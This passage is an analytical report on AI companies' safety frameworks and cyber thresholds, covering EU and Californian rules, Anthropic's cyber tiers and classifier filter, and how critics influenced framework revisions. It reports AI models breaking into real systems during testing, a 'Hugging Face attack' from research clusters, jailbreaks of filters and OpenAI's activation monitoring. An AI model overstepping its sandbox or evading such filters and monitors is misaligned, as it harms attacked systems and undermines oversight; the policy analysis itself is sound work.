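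Outsiders could start running the TLO part of the proposal now, since it needs only a standard test and access to the model. The audits would be harder to start because, as the researchers point out, no existing body can compel a company to hand over the evidence for a shared minimum standard, or penalize one whose claims about its safeguards turn out to be wrong.

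## What governments and their institutes have said and required

A government can comment on a company's safety framework, test its models, or pass a law about what the framework must contain. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mostly test models. The European Union's AI Office oversees the rules for the most capable models.

The official comments on frameworks discussed here are general, and none criticizes a named company's cyber threshold. They don't settle whether Anthropic needs one, or whether OpenAI and Google apply theirs properly. Institutes' test results can't settle these questions either, because they measure a model's hacking ability and don't evaluate the company's policy.

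### The International AI Safety Report

The closest thing to a joint official assessment is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD have representatives on its advisory panel, and staff of the UK institute help run its secretariat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks and found that the number had more than doubled in 2025. They say the update does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

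The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists advanced cyber capabilities among the risks that most frameworks focus on. Its main finding about the frameworks is that developers define tiers and thresholds differently, test at different intervals, and leave different margins between a worrying test result and the threshold. They also promise different responses, with some including deletion of a model's weights and others only a pause in development.

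That last difference matters a good deal for hacking, because a developer that pauses work on a dangerous model still has the weights, and a foreign intelligence service could steal them.

As an example of precaution in practice, the November update cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to hacking when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability. Anthropic's RSP had no cyber rule that the company could apply in this way.

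Government thresholds may be no better than industry ones. Jackson and colleagues call government thresholds "vague or high-level" and say industry thresholds typically lack a specific account of how an attack would happen.

### The UK institute's simulated attack

The UK institute's most relevant work on cyber is TLO, the 32-step simulated network takeover that Anterola and colleagues used in their estimate of expected harm. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two.

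Ten runs per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally capable and completed eight of the 20 runs in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. The results show that both models can finish the course but are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is the better attacker.

A long course also makes progress look sudden. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that success on one step does not affect the next, and that a single failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is then the chance of passing one step, multiplied by itself 32 times:

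| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

The arithmetic shows that a modest gain in reliability could take a model from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time, although real runs are more complicated because steps differ in difficulty and a model can try again after a mistake. A developer that waited for the first completed run might get its warning only one model before the dangerous one. Tracking how many steps its models complete would give it more notice. The International AI Safety Report found that developers handle this sort of margin differently.

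The consequences of a completed run depend on the company's framework. OpenAI's High threshold includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, so completing TLO is direct evidence that a model has reached it, although OpenAI could argue that a simulated network is easier than a real one. Google would still have to estimate how much harm the skill could cause, because its threshold is based on expected harm. Under Anthropic's RSP, a completed run has no fixed consequence.

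Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The UK institute is not a regulator, so it could not have forced Anthropic to do this.

A threshold at one company would not keep the skill from spreading for long either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best freely downloadable models are less than a year behind the best restricted ones in general ability. Hacking ability may not follow general ability closely, but if it does, then by some time in 2027 anyone might be able to download a model that can complete TLO.

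### The European Union's code of practice

The EU comes closest to requiring a cyber threshold. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models on the European market. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how to meet those duties. An introduction on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act describes the chapter as one way of complying, so a company may choose another. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

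The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories as of December 2025. Meta and xAI are not on the list, although xAI signed the safety and security chapter only.

A signatory to the Code must assess four risks every time, whatever it thinks of its own model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the nonprofit's ratings of AI companies, lists them as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Code's definition of cyber offence covers making large attacks more damaging and making them easier for people who could not have carried them out before.

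CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure as a cycle. The company estimates how likely and severe each risk is, then decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the risk, repeating this until every risk is acceptable. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarizes Measure 4.2, which requires the company to base its decisions to develop, release and use a model on the result.

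Measure 4.1, which covers thresholds, requires a signatory to define tiers for each of the four risks based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for cyber.

A company following the Code cannot leave cyber out, as Anthropic does in its RSP, or wait until a model has passed every existing tier before defining a higher one. But the company still chooses the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable, subject to scrutiny by the AI Office, so two companies could both follow the Code and set their highest tiers at very different levels.

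*Safety and Security Framework* (2025), METR's template for companies that want to comply, shows what a complete response would look like. It defines tiers for each risk, lists the safeguards required at each tier, and explains how the company judges the remaining risk.

The requirement that tiers be measurable could be demanding. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* described OpenAI's indicators as mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests or scores. It also classed Google's cyber threshold as qualitative. Outsiders had already made similar complaints about missing pass marks, but under the Code this is a matter of compliance as well as good practice. "Measurable" need not mean a published score, though. A company could argue that expert judgement backed by several tests is a measurement, which would be reasonable if the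 company explained how the experts reached their conclusion.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies on companies to write their own rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release reports on their models and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law also protects employees who report violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or started to train, a model using a very large amount of computing power.

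SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law does not set those thresholds, but it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of its developer or user.

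The condition about human oversight leaves a large gap. The definition covers a terrorist who uses a model's advice to build a biological weapon, however closely he directs the model, but it may not cover a hacker who directs a model through an attack on a power grid, even if the damage runs to billions of dollars. The two cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 show how hard the condition is to apply. The criminal who extorted 17 organizations gave his agent instructions and a cover story, so a human was involved throughout. In the Chinese espionage campaign, AI agents did 80–90% of the tactical work, and lawyers could argue about whether the remaining human part was meaningful. Neither case seems to have caused harm on the scale the law requires, but a larger attack could raise the same problem.

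The EU's definition is broader here because it includes making attacks easier for human criminals. A company whose cyber threshold covers only a model acting alone could meet California's requirements and still have more to do to meet the EU's.

Enforcement is the other weak point. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Three months later, the Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on documents OpenAI had published.

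Under SB 53, that complaint about the wording of OpenAI's misalignment safeguards could lead to a fine, whereas before the law it would have been a dispute about whether the company had kept a voluntary promise. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to write them loosely, since a vague threshold is harder to breach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final form closely follows California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not name cyberattacks, but it covered crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention, so it had much the same gap.

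CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. That helps explain why neither state sets its own cyber threshold. As Jackson and colleagues had pointed out, the industry had no agreed threshold to copy.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

SB 53 led Anthropic to write a second framework, this one with cyber tiers. When Anthropic announced the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said it would use the document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain a voluntary policy on what it considers best practice. The new framework covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic has since added harmful manipulation to its description,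 which brings the list into line with the EU's four compulsory risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the two cyber tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model gives meaningful technical help with active cyber operations, using known techniques. It may automate some of the work, but it still needs human input to complete a large operation.
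- **Tier 2:** the model conducts operations completely and autonomously, develops novel offensive capabilities, and persists by adapting.

Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says it is getting closer to Tier 2. The company has seen the model complete more and more tasks on its own but has "yet to see novel offensive capability".

The boundary between the tiers is close to California's, since both depend largely on whether a human is still involved. Tier 2 also requires the model to be inventive and persistent. A model that could run a devastating attack alone using only familiar methods therefore seems to fall between the two tiers. If Anthropic reads the tier strictly, this is a serious omission, because familiar methods work well against hospitals and small businesses that have not installed old security updates.

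The tiers are also far apart compared with OpenAI's levels. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, even if it cannot run a whole operation. Mythos 5.1 might well qualify, judging by the tests in the system card:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: full working exploits in 250 attempts | 245 | 221 | 131 |
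| OSS-Fuzz: targets or trials with the top score, full control of the program's execution | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| OSS-Fuzz: trials with any success at finding a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |

In the Firefox test, the model had to turn crashes found by an earlier Claude model into working attacks. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to get past. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model had to find flaws in patched versions of open-source programs without clues about the particular target. The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but the two Mythos models were much better than Opus 5 at exploiting them.

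These results support Anthropic's statement that the model is improving, but they are little help in judging whether it has reached Tier 2. The other two capability tests in the cyber chapter, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, also measure how well a model builds exploits. None of the four requires a model to break into a network, move through it and stay there while defenders respond. A course like TLO comes closer to testing what separates the tiers, but it would not test novelty, since a model can take over a simulated network with known techniques. Readers therefore have to rely on Anthropic's judgement about novelty, which the system card does not define. A new flaw in a common program is novel in one sense, but Anthropic may mean a new kind of attack.

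### What follows from a tier

According to the system card, the tiers "inform which mitigations we need to develop" before Anthropic releases a model for broad use. That is more than the RSP contains on cyber, but less definite than a threshold with a list of required safeguards. The commitment applies to broad release, whereas in July's incidents Anthropic's models broke into real systems during testing, before a rule about public release could have helped. OpenAI's Critical level also covers development.

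Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1's test results were strong enough to justify extra blocks, even though the model was still in Tier 1, which alone did not seem to require them. The public version, Fable 5.1, has a two-stage filter. A probe reads the model's internal activity to pick out conversations related to cyber, and a separate model then helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Because the filter triggered consistently in all the capability tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

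That conclusion depends on attackers failing to get around the filter. Anthropic calls getting around it "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and has found no critical jailbreaks. It defines a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find, is easy to turn into an attack, and works across many tasks on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A jailbreak that worked just as well but was hard to find might not qualify, and a state intelligence service could have the resources to look for one.

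Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. This helps companies check their own software, but it offers less protection to open-source projects, whose code attackers can read as easily as defenders can.

The claim that Anthropic has no cyber threshold is true of its RSP. But the company has also published cyber tiers, it places new models in them, and the tiers affect which safeguards it develops. Whether they amount to a threshold depends on how firmly they bind the company. The tiers also rate only what a model can do, so Anthropic's Risk Reports still lack an overall rating of cyber risk once safeguards are in place.

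The compliance framework is stronger in one respect than a new row in the RSP would be. SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed cyber from the RSP in February 2026 without giving a reason in the policy, but it would have to explain dropping the cyber tiers from its compliance framework. Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly".

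OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic's compliance document both contain cyber tiers. OpenAI's tiers add to the cyber thresholds already in its Preparedness Framework, whereas Anthropic's main policy has no cyber tiers.

In the RSP, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as SB 53's, elsewhere. A billion-dollar cyberattack could then be catastrophic under California law without threatening to destabilize global systems. Anthropic may regard this separation as sensible.

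Anthropic's own proposals for legislation make that harder to maintain. In December 2025, its examples of the serious risks a federal law should address were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and misaligned AI, but its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber as one of four catastrophic risks the law should address. Anthropic wants developers of the most capable models to test for these risks, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The proposal's threshold for computing power used in training is a tenth of the one in SB 53, and developers would also have to meet a threshold for revenue or research spending.

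Anthropic is thus asking governments to treat cyber as a catastrophic risk for the whole industry, while its own policy on catastrophic risk, the RSP, has no cyber threshold. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic uses "catastrophic" differently in each document. But they weaken Williams and Freund's suggestion that Anthropic left cyber out of the RSP because it thought the harm was unlikely to be catastrophic.

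## Whether criticism changed later framework versions

Outsiders have complained about the cyber provisions of most major frameworks, and developers revise those frameworks often. Many revisions therefore come after a complaint, which is weak evidence that the complaint caused them. Criticism is a likely cause if:

- someone made a specific criticism before the revision
- the revision fixes what the critic complained about
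- the developer credits the criticism
- no rival cause explains the timing as well

The main rival causes are legal deadlines, new test results, security incidents and competitors' moves.

Whether a company credits its critics is the least reliable of these signs. A company may take a critic's advice without acknowledging it, or thank its readers for a change it had already planned. If a change closely matches the criticism and other explanations are weak, it is plausible that the criticism influenced the change, even when the company credits nobody.

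Critics wanted AI developers to publish frameworks, but a pledge to publish safety policies, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, explains why so many companies did so within a year. METR (2025) counted sixteen companies that made the pledge at the summit and four that joined later. METR's 2024 comparison covered three policies, but by March 2025 there were twelve, including Meta's and xAI's. Critics may have helped persuade governments to ask for the pledge.

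### The revisions since 2024

The table covers the five developers' main frameworks but not the separate compliance documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for particular laws.

| Developer | Earlier criticism | Next revision | Change to cyber | Reason given | Rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2024: a think tank asks for narrower thresholds, such as one for cyber | RSP 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Cyber listed for investigation, no threshold | Lessons from the policy's first year | Internal compliance review |
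| Anthropic | October 2024: AI Lab Watch reports the missing threshold | RSP 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025; RSP 3.0, 24 February 2026 | None in 2.1 or 2.2; 3.0 removes the category | None for cyber | General rewrite of the policy |
| Anthropic | 2026: two reviews of version 3.0 point out the removal | RSP 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | None | Readers' queries about other wording (3.1) | No change to explain |
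| OpenAI | No specific cyber complaint identified | Preparedness Framework v2, 15 April 2025 | Medium level and a productivity figure dropped | Sharper focus, clearer guidance | Competitors' moves |
| OpenAI | April 2025 to February 2026: unclear rule on misalignment safeguards; Critical safeguards undecided | Rewrite promised on 18 August 2026, apparently unpublished at the end of November | None yet | More capable models and the Hugging Face attack | Test results and a security incident |
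| Google DeepMind | By June 2025: no published pass mark | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Threshold set at extra expected harm "at severe scale", still no pass mark | Not established | EU code of practice |
| Meta | June 2025: weak testing. January 2026: too much attention to novel attacks, unclear baselines | Version 2, 2026 | First outcome now covers targets with typical security | Regular review | Real AI-assisted attacks; California's law |
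| xAI | No specific cyber complaint identified | Version of 30 December 2025 | Reliance on refusals; more thresholds planned | Compliance with California's law | The same law |
| xAI | January 2026: Berkeley researchers record no cyber threshold | Version of 30 June 2026 | Cyber becomes a core risk; no threshold stated | EU code of practice | The same code; more capable models |

Stein-Perlman wanted Google to explain what test result would cross the threshold, but Google's revision refers to "severe scale" and doesn't specify a result. Google partly explains its reasoning in its later report on Gemini 3 Pro. But California's law and the EU's code both call for reports on individual models, so these rules account for the added explanation at least as well as his criticism does.

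OpenAI's 2025 revision is harder to connect to any critic. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on the risks that matter most and make its guidance clearer. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so it was clearly considering competitors. The revision removed the Medium level, which had included a rare numerical example, a model that more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks. The remaining High and Critical levels had no such figure, and nine months later the Berkeley researchers complained about vague wording.

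### What Anthropic changed for its readers

The clearest case of influence does not involve cyber risk. Anthropic's RSP 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company replaced it with version 3.1 on 2 April. Anthropic explains in its version history that readers had noticed two places where the wording could be clearer.

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the threshold for AI that automates research referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI's overall capabilities would improve twice as fast, or only that each researcher would become twice as productive. Anthropic confirmed that it meant overall capabilities.

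The two readings can give different results. Suppose a model doubles researchers' productivity, but a shortage of computing power holds back their experiments, so overall progress speeds up by only 40%. The model would reach the threshold on the second reading but not on Anthropic's. The clarification therefore probably disappointed anyone who had assumed the stricter rule, although Anthropic wrote that neither of its two changes significantly altered the policy.

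In the other clarification, Anthropic states that it remains free to pause development even when the RSP does not require it to. It already had that freedom, so this clarification also required nothing new of the company.

Version 3.1 easily passes the test. Readers raised specific points, Anthropic revised the text to address them and credited the readers, and no law or incident explains the rewording that spring. The changes also fit a promise from October 2024, when Anthropic admitted to some ambiguities in its first policy and said it would clarify such things proactively.

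In the cyber category, however, critics had asked for a threshold, or at least reported the lack of one, and Anthropic removed the limited cyber provisions it had. Competitors' moves don't explain this either, since the Frontier Model Forum had just reported that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

Anthropic could have reconsidered in any of the four versions that followed. It was evidently willing to rework a threshold when it saw a reason to, because in version 3.3 it revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger better.

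Even finding the removal took some effort, because Anthropic's version history lists no redline (a marked-up comparison with the previous text) for version 3.0, though the company published them for 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been close to unreadable, but readers needed a guide to what had been removed more for 3.0 than for the later versions.

Anthropic most likely treated the two issues so differently because rewording a sentence commits it to nothing new, while a cyber threshold would commit it to safeguards on some of its models' most commercially useful skills. Anthropic may also disagree with its critics about whether cyber belongs in the policy. Criticism could even have backfired, since deleting a category with few commitments is easier than adding commitments to it, but nothing Anthropic has published supports that.

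It is less clear whether criticism led to the earlier change, in RSP 2.0. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked for narrower types of risk in March 2024, and that October Anthropic separated weapons of mass destruction from cyber, which matches half of the request. But Anthropic attributed the October changes to a review of its first year under the policy, when it had not met the policy's exact requirements in several cases. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

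The same review found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Stein-Perlman criticized developers for poor elicitation in June 2025, eight months after Anthropic had admitted the problem, so that criticism could not have prompted the admission.

### Meta's second version

Meta has come closest to answering a specific criticism of a cyber threshold. In January 2026, the Berkeley researchers objected that Meta's first outcome, the takeover of a fully patched corporate network, drew attention away from ordinary attacks.

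That outcome is much broader in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy. It covers an attack on any environment with security practices "typical for that class of environment", if the attack causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A model that helped criminals break into many hospitals, which often run old software, would have fallen outside the old wording but could fall within the new one.

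Meta also changed the baseline in its network scenario. The old version compared the cost of an attack with the price of black-market services. The new one compares the attack's cost and speed with what would be feasible without frontier AI. This addresses the Berkeley complaint about baselines, because small improvements add up when measured against attacks made without frontier AI.

The match is far from complete. "Significant financial loss" is as vague as the phrases the researchers objected to, because Meta attaches no amount to it. A $500,000 ransom could close a small clinic but would be a minor loss for a large bank. None of the three cyber scenarios mentions the attacker's skill, although Meta says its threat scenarios distinguish between high- and low-skill attackers, and the chemical and biological ones do.

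Meta's examples of abilities that would enable the first outcome raise a further problem. The first example is running an entire intrusion in "hardened" company networks without setting off alarms. A developer that tested mainly for this would again be looking for impressive attacks. Meta also lists more ordinary skills, including highly targeted phishing on a massive scale, so the seriousness of this problem depends on which abilities it tests most thoroughly.

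Stein-Perlman had also complained that Meta drew conclusions from tests in which its model underperformed, and version 2 includes much of what he asked for. Meta now intends to assess risk "with maximum elicitation in mind", using the tools that would be available in the proposed deployment. It promises to publish a preparedness report with each release, covering how testers elicited the model's abilities, how much time and money they spent, and, where figures are available, how human experts compare.

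Meta does not credit him or the Berkeley researchers when explaining its threat models. It refers to its own experts and to "engagements with governments, external experts, and the wider AI community", which may or may not have included them. The Berkeley paper may also have come too late to influence version 2, which Meta could have been drafting by January 2026.

The other explanations for Meta's changes are fairly strong. The criminal who extorted 17 organizations in 2025 had already shown that ordinary attacks were getting easier, so Meta did not need to learn this from a research paper. California's law probably shaped the document too. Meta plans to send the relevant authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models and to protect employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the law requires both. The law also requires reports on new models, but it does less to explain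 Meta's promises about elicitation and human experts. Critics can reasonably claim to have helped bring about those promises and the changes on typical security.

### xAI after its reliance on refusals

In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) still relied on refusals to prevent cyberattacks, arguing that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional. It planned to add more thresholds tied to other benchmarks. xAI already named a suitable benchmark, Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and could have simply used a score on it as a cyber threshold.

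xAI (2026) did not set one when its next framework took effect on 30 June. It now counts malicious hacking among four core risks, and it no longer argues that its models are worse than a professional. Instead it accepts that frontier models running as agents can already give "meaningful uplift" in reconnaissance, exploit development and the execution of attacks. The original reason for relying on refusals has therefore gone from the text, but no cyber threshold has replaced it.

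xAI did add something. It promises to test its models against known and unpublished jailbreaks, filter requests and monitor models in use. It will continue to develop or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it may reserve a model's full functions for trusted partners. A company that kept these promises would be doing a good deal more than training a model to refuse.

But readers cannot tell when the stronger measures would apply. xAI mentions reviewing "risk tiers" for each type of risk but does not describe them. It has also removed the numerical limits it used to publish, one on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions and another requiring models to lie less than half the time on a benchmark that pressures them to lie. It no longer mentions Cybench either. xAI may have defined its tiers in an unreleased document, but the public version now covers cyber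 risk more broadly and is harder to check.

The law explains both revisions better than criticism does. xAI dated the December version two days before California's law took effect and stated that the framework complied with it. The June version cites the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI had signed, and lists as its core risks the four that the code requires signatories to address.

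The structure of the June document is further evidence. xAI covers risk identification, "systemic risk analysis" and "systemic risk acceptance determination" before safeguards. In May, OpenAI used almost the same headings in the same order in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to fit the EU code. The two rivals are unlikely to have chosen that phrasing independently. Unlike xAI, OpenAI included a section on risk tiers, with cyber offence first.

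Outside experts have also shaped xAI's policy by working with the company instead of publishing complaints about it. In December xAI credited SecureBio, RAND and two other organizations with helping it identify the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, so that filters could block help with those steps. The result was far more specific than anything xAI has written on cyber. The company was then still working on an equivalent list for hacking.

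### OpenAI's promised rewrite

OpenAI promised two changes to its Preparedness Framework in 2026 and had apparently published neither by the end of November. In February it promised to clarify the rule on misalignment safeguards that the Midas Project accused it of breaking, and in August it promised to rewrite the whole document.

The first promise looks like a response to criticism, because Stein-Perlman had already called the rule ambiguous. But OpenAI did not mention him, and the release of GPT-5.3-Codex gave the company a strong reason of its own to reread the rule.

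OpenAI publicly gave its reasons for the rewrite on 18 August. It cited the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, and wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. It also told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Axios reported that models were now reaching thresholds OpenAI had imagined in a document written mostly in 2023.

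The attack changed OpenAI's practice much faster than any criticism had. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting that work resume.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

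This comes closer to what the Midas Project wanted in February, though under those targets a model could still continue for up to an hour after the first flag. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. The company accepted that increase within weeks of the attack, but nearly ten months after promising to clarify one rule, it had not published the new wording.

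OpenAI's test results are enough to explain the Critical rating, although critics might claim some credit for it. In July, Johnston and Calvin pressed OpenAI on whether the models behind the attack had reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached it, and based the rating on tests of Astra.

OpenAI has since described parts of its new approach without putting them into the framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally each document would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, an organized argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this a goal to build towards and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

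By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It says the Hugging Face attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It has not credited a critic as plainly for any change to its cyber safeguards.

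In the meantime, the old thresholds remain in use. CNA reported on 5 November that OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

California's law may not bind a company to practices it describes only in blog posts, so OpenAI can probably change its new rules with less explanation until it moves them into a framework.

The rewrite could also loosen the framework. OpenAI is revising its highest cyber threshold, Critical, just after a model reached it, which is when Mowshowitz expects developers to find a way around their own rules. OpenAI says its new approach will build on the existing framework. When the new version is published, critics will want to check whether Critical still describes the same abilities and whether its safeguards have become specific.

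### Why grades and counts settle little

The Future of Life Institute also grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which includes key recommendations and highlights of companies' progress. To show that the index influenced a company's framework, one would have to find a specific recommendation in one edition and a matching change to the framework before the next. A better overall grade would not be enough, because the grade reflects many things besides cyber.

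The timing of the grades is also a problem. The institute published its summer edition in July 2026, days or weeks after xAI's new framework took effect and before OpenAI announced its rewrite. A grade from that edition could easily miss a change the company had just made or was about to make.

Developers' own documents offer little evidence that such grades influenced them. Anthropic's version history, OpenAI's August statement and xAI's June framework do not mention any rating. In December, xAI said it had consulted technical standards and the Frontier Model Forum's best practices, but these came from standard-setters and competitors, and consulting them did not lead xAI to set a cyber threshold.

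The revisions are also too few to estimate how often criticism works. Six revisions in the table changed a cyber provision: Anthropic's versions 2.0 and 3.0, and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. On a generous count, two of the six moved towards what critics wanted, Meta's fairly clearly and xAI's only in part. If these were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 78%, so developers might almost never move in the critics' direction, or might usually do so.

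Several companies were preparing for the same laws at the same time, so their revisions aren't independent. There is also no comparison group of frameworks that nobody criticized, so even a high rate of revision after criticism would not show that critics caused the changes.

Some matches between critics' requests and later framework changes will also occur by chance, because critics ask for so many things. If they make 20 requests, and a developer has an independent 10% chance of adopting each one for its own reasons, the chance that it adopts at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A single match is therefore very little evidence that criticism changed the framework.
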